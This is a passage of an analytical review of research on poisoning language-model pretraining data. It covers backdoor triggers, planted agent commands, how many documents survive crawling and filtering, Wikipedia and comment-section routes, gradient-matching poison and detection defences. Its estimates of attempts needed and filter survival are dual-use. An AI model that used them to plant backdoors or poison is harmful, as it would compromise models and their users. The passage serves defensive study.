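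Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a pattern of response, which later conversations can overwrite, whereas the model comes to believe a stated rule. Clean SFT teaches the model how to act as an agent without contradicting that belief. This resembles a result from Slocum and colleagues, whose models often reasoned from planted claims in tasks that never mentioned those claims.

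However, the prose documents also came in more styles than the demonstrations, 50 compared with 20, across the same number of topics. If each combination of topic and style yielded one document, there were about 500,000 prose documents and 200,000 demonstrations in the same amount of text. The greater variety or number of prose documents could account for some of the gap. Demonstrations can also be effective, since Zhang and colleagues used them to plant a gibberish backdoor that survived post-training.

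### Complexity and the number of documents

The 1.4% success rate with 2,500 documents, a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, came from about 22 of some 32,000 attempts. The clean models never produced the command, so the effect is probably real, but it is far weaker than the gibberish backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with slightly less text.

In additional runs, Hu and colleagues gave each model a corpus suited to its size. With 250 documents, none of the five agents they trained produced the command. This shows that 250 documents aren't enough for every behaviour and document length. It doesn't contradict the gibberish result, because these documents were short and totalled only about 50,000 tokens.

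The additional runs and one run from the main corpus also form a small fixed-count test, because the training data for each of the three agents in the table included 50,000 documents with the rare trigger.

| Parameters | Corpus | Poisoned share | Command at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
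| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results are not similar, as they should be if only the count mattered, and success doesn't fall steadily down the table, as it should if the share mattered, unless larger models made up for it. The middle result is also higher than all three runs in which models of the same size were trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents, the highest of which reached 9.4%. With one run per row and so much variation between repeated runs, we can't tell whether this behaviour follows a fixed count, a fixed fraction or something else.

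The weaker results may come from the need for an exact output rather than from the complexity of the behaviour. The command is simple in that it is nearly the same text every time, but the model has to get that text right. Suppose a command has 20 tokens and the model gives each correct token the same probability. At 90% per token, it writes the whole command 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Gibberish has no correct tokens, so the model could pass the gibberish test much earlier in training. An exact output may therefore need more documents even if the model learns the trigger equally fast.

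But the two studies differ in more than complexity, since the command also had to survive post-training and compete with the user's task. The same command had very different success rates depending on the trigger, the prompts and the form of the documents, so the number of documents needed doesn't depend on the behaviour alone. To isolate the effect of complexity, an experiment would have to plant gibberish and a fixed command in the same corpus, with equal numbers of similar documents, and test both before and after the same post-training.

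Even that would cover only behaviours a model can memorise as a string. Hu and colleagues did not test commands that adapt to the computer the agent is using, triggers that depend on a combination of conditions, or security flaws tailored to each program. They leave open whether pretraining poison can plant such behaviours as durably.

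## How many planted documents reach the training data

All these experiments began with poisoned documents already in the corpus. A real attacker has to publish text on the web and hope that a developer trains on it. Most web text never reaches the training data, so the attacker may need to plant many more documents than the model has to be trained on.

### From a web page to a training example

A crawler (a program that follows links and saves pages) first has to reach the planted page. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of running their own crawler. Another program then extracts the main text and drops menus and code. Filters discard pages that are in the wrong language or seem low-quality, and deduplication removes copies. The developer may train on only a sample of the remaining pages, and may repeat sources it considers especially good.

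If an attacker plants n documents, a share s of them survives all these steps, and the model trains on each survivor r times, the number it sees is

k = n × s × r

Suppose the crawler reaches 40% of the planted pages, extraction keeps the text of 70% of those, 10% of those pass the filters, and the developer samples half of what remains. Then s is 1.4%, and 20,000 planted documents become 280. If the developer repeats that source three times (r = 3), the model trains on 840 copies. Zhang and colleagues note that Wikipedia is in virtually all pretraining mixtures and that developers often give it extra weight, so r may be highest for the sources developers trust most.

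Documents on the same site often survive or disappear together, which a single value of s does not capture. Some website owners feed poisoned text to AI crawlers, using public tools studied in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). One tool generates new text for every request, and a test crawl of a similar site suggested that a crawler would stop only when it reached its own limits. Such a site could make n very large, but a developer who blocks the domain removes all of its pages at once.

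### Editing Wikipedia

The best-known estimate of an attacker's access comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Developers usually take Wikipedia's text from its regular snapshots, so a malicious edit can enter a dataset even if a volunteer reverts it soon after the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of edit records, without making any edits themselves, and estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. Zhang and colleagues based their figure of 0.27% of the OLMo data on this estimate.

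That figure is closer to an upper bound than a prediction, because it assumes that the attacker tries to edit every article. Carlini and colleagues say that limits on editing and bans would probably keep a real attacker well below it. But if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents, the attacker doesn't need 0.27% of the corpus. At a survival rate of 6.5%, getting 250 edits into a snapshot would take about 3,800 attempts. That is far fewer than trying to edit every article, but still a lot for the encyclopedia's volunteers to overlook. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments averaged about 1,260 words, and edits of that length would be conspicuous.

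Across 35 other language editions of Wikipedia, the estimated survival rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshots and reported them to Wikipedia. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect an estimated 89.5% of them. Holding each snapshot for a day so that editors could correct it would raise the share of malicious edits caught before release from 50% to 90%. An attacker would then need five times as many edits to get the same number into the released snapshot.

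### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is only a small part of a modern corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, considers public comment sections instead. The researchers inserted comments into saved Common Crawl pages, rather than posting on live sites, and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3, an open corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies together the shares of pages that pass each stage.

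| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the curation filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, so only about 6,300 would lead to a posted comment. However, only about 23% of the pages with comments appeared to accept them from visitors without an account.

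The filters removed most of the pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. Pages with planted comments passed at a rate of 5.5%, not much below the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Revising the planted comments in response to the filters' decisions didn't significantly improve their survival. Deduplication had no effect, probably because it compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page.

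The estimate's weak point is its target of 250 surviving comments. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain only 12,500 tokens, while the 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor contained 420,000. If the number of poisoned tokens matters rather than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and more than 6 million attempts. The estimate also takes its survival rate from fluent questions and answers comparing rival products, but its target of 250 from documents containing gibberish.

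Graf and colleagues also point out that comments could affect 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to try to comment on every page in the crawl to reach that level, and each affected document would contain only one short comment among the page's ordinary text.

Poison that reaches the corpus may still have little effect on the finished chatbot. In Graf and colleagues' preference experiments, poison at 0.1% of the training tokens raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the chosen company by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

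An attacker could not use online advertisements to plant text in the training data. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because Common Crawl saves a page's original code without running the scripts that would load the advertisements.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, and researchers suspect that it is meant to influence language models. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site were in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of roughly 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

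A page can appear in a crawl without any developer having trained on it. To look for signs of training, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued the article word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so the test couldn't cover them. The results for older material were mixed.

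| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English | About 40,000 pages | Not testable |
| An article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 copies | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge, a pro-China network of websites | Pages without their article text | No |

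The RT result is good evidence that the model trained on the article, although other websites may also have carried copies. The result doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers to ordinary questions. The model may have failed to reproduce Reliable Russian News because Meta filtered it out, or because the model trained on it without memorising it. Glassbridge's articles, like the online advertisements, load through scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. A press release distributed through the same network didn't depend on scripts, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.

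DFRLab's tests don't establish its claim that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. Whether the pages do so should depend on how much other text covers the same topics and on what each developer filters out. DFRLab also says that only full retraining can remove harmful content from a model, but in experiments, further training on clean data has weakened some planted behaviours.

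In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi looked beyond the raw crawl and checked Nemotron, a training dataset curated by NVIDIA, against a list of 306 domains associated with Pravda. Matching documents made up 30 per million in the dataset's high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. He suggests that subtle propaganda is hard for filters to detect.

A simpler explanation may be that the list caught many ordinary newspaper articles, which a quality filter ought to keep. "Pravda" means "truth", and established newspapers in Ukraine and Slovakia also have it in their names. In Brandizzi's search of Common Crawl, matches went back to 2013, and about two thirds of those he analysed by language were in Ukrainian or Slovak. He classed only about 2.68% of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda.

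### What each filter can catch

If 250 poisoned documents must survive and a filter removes 90% of them, the attacker has to plant 2,500. At 99% the number is 25,000, and at 99.9% it is 250,000. If an attacker can plant a million documents, the filter must remove more than 99.975% of them to leave fewer than 250.

These multiples assume that the filter treats each document independently. But poisoned documents of the same kind tend to share the features a filter looks for. A filter that removes 99% of all poison might remove every document written for one attack and none for another.

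Gibberish is the easiest kind of poison to catch, since a perplexity filter can detect it. Zhang and colleagues expect toxicity filters to detect some jailbreak documents, but developers don't apply every filter to every source. OLMo's developers, for example, did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity. Deduplication removes repeated copies of a planted document but does little against documents that vary in wording.

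Planted documents written in ordinary prose are much harder to catch. A false claim about a printer can have normal grammar, low perplexity and a respectable quality score. A filter based on style can identify it only if the attacker's writing has some recognisable habit. The knowledge-graph check for medical claims examines content, but it needs a reliable list of established facts.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in clearer prose before training, which acts as an unintended filter. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rewrite four kinds of poison in this way.

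| Poison | What they looked for afterwards | Documents that still contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger with garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt | The repeated phrase | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Favouring one product or company | The claim | 65.3% |

After rewriting, 70.0% of the jailbreak documents still contained the harmful content, but most had lost the trigger, and without the trigger there is no backdoor. At the rates in the table, about 21,000 gibberish documents would have to go into rewriting for 250 to survive, but only about 380 documents that make a false comparison.

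The poison that works in the smallest quantities is therefore also among the easiest to remove. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents through a curation pipeline before training. False claims pass through curation more easily, but they compete with clean text on the same topic and may need far more than 250 documents. The documents that Hu and colleagues found most effective against agents were also ordinary prose, but they numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

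### Poison that doesn't contain the behaviour

A developer who discovers that a phrase triggers gibberish can search the corpus for that phrase and find the documents responsible. This search would fail against the poison in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, ICLR 2026), because neither the secret prompt nor the secret response appears in the training data.

The method relies on gradient overlap, which lets a training step on one text teach the model another. The researchers searched for texts whose gradients, g_p, pointed as nearly as possible in the same direction as the gradient of the secret, g_s. They measured the match by

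cos(g_s, g_p) = (g_s · g_p) / (|g_s| |g_p|)

which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when there is no overlap. Training on these texts pushes the model towards the secret without ever showing it.

The largest model in *Winter Soldier* has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens. A poisoned share of less than 0.005% is therefore fewer than 500,000 tokens, an upper limit close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents. The similarity may be a coincidence, and the experiments didn't vary the corpus size while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed.

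The poisoned texts were detectable, however. They read as jumbled fragments, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them low quality. The paper also reports that a perplexity filter would catch them. It gives their average perplexity as 8.6, which would be normal for fluent English, so the number is probably a logarithm, which would make the actual perplexity about 5,400. Deduplication would also have removed some of the poison, because it included repeated texts.

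Producing such texts requires a trained model and knowledge of the target's tokenizer and architecture, although texts made with one model size also worked on other sizes. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that later versions might be harder to spot. If someone managed to write them as fluent prose, neither a search for the behaviour nor a quality filter would find them.

### Tracing text to its source

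A developer can also judge a document by where it came from. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page over time to see what visitors have added. These methods could catch fluent poison because they don't depend on how the text reads. But the researchers didn't test these methods, which would also remove useful discussions.

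Carlini and colleagues tested one check on image datasets, many of which are published as lists of web addresses. Anyone who later controls an address can replace its image. To guard against this, the dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The maintainers of six datasets adopted the idea after the researchers contacted them.

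Rejecting images that no longer match their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized them. The researchers also looked for signs that anyone had replaced images in two datasets to poison them, and found none.

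A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded it, so it can't help if the original was already poisoned. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl has no trusted reference copy to compare with. They mention an alternative, which is to accept information only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to poison more sites, but information that appears on only one site would be lost.

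The secrets in *Winter Soldier* let a dataset's owner check whether someone else's model has learned them. The owner checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's ℓ most probable next tokens. If the model has never trained on the dataset, the chance of a match is ℓ/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With ℓ = 20 and V = 49,136, that is about 0.04% per token. All five tokens of one response would match by chance about once in 10¹⁷ trials.

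In the largest model, four secrets with five-token responses gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. A common test for whether a model has trained on particular texts gave a much weaker result, a p-value of 0.025, on 1,000 ordinary training samples. The new test can give very strong evidence that a developer used a dataset, but only if the owner planted the secrets beforehand. It can't find poison planted by someone else.

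### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

A developer who doesn't know the trigger will have difficulty detecting the poisoning. The gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues didn't show on ordinary prompts, and the secrets in *Winter Soldier* didn't appear even when the researchers tried random characters and random tokens.

Guessing triggers one by one is impractical even if they are short. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token sequences, and trying a million per second would take about four years. A search can do better if the model also responds to phrases that resemble the trigger, because each partial response shows where to look next. Later training on clean data may remove these partial responses but leave the backdoor in place.

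A developer can inspect a model's internal activations without guessing the trigger. But Slocum and colleagues needed known examples of planted claims to train their probes, and the probes still missed some other planted claims. A developer facing an unknown attacker would have no known examples to train on.

Souly and colleagues leave detecting backdoors in trained models to future work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones survive the commercial pipeline. The known backdoors would also be a fair test for new detection methods.

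### Whether a fixed count favours attackers

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as corpora grow because the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed. If an attack instead needed 0.001% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, about 89,000 poisoned documents would have to survive filtering. With a filter that removes 99% of them, the attacker would have to plant 8.9 million. With a fixed count of 250, the attacker would have to plant only 25,000 to get past the same filter.

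The argument depends on s staying the same as corpora grow. That is plausible if developers include more of the open web, but much less plausible if they repeat selected sources or generate text with other models. Attackers can plant text through comments and Wikipedia edits, but neither study put text on live pages and tracked whether it reached a trained model.

Souly and colleagues also argue that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first. The defender can then adapt, inspecting both the dataset and the trained model. A document published today may have to pass filters that don't exist yet. If the developer finds one poisoned document, it can search for others with the same phrase, site or account, which may be enough to defeat a small attack.

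The first poisoned document is hard to find. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 8.9 billion documents of the length used in the gibberish experiments. If a filter flags 250 poisoned documents but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones, the poisoned documents will be mixed with about 8.9 million clean ones. That is too many to review by hand, but the developer can discard everything the filter flags and lose only about 0.1% of its data.

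That solution works for gibberish and other poison with visible flaws. To catch most poison written in fluent prose, a filter would have to flag a much larger share of the corpus, and the developer would lose more useful text. Moving second therefore helps the developer only if the poison differs from clean data in a way the developer can measure.
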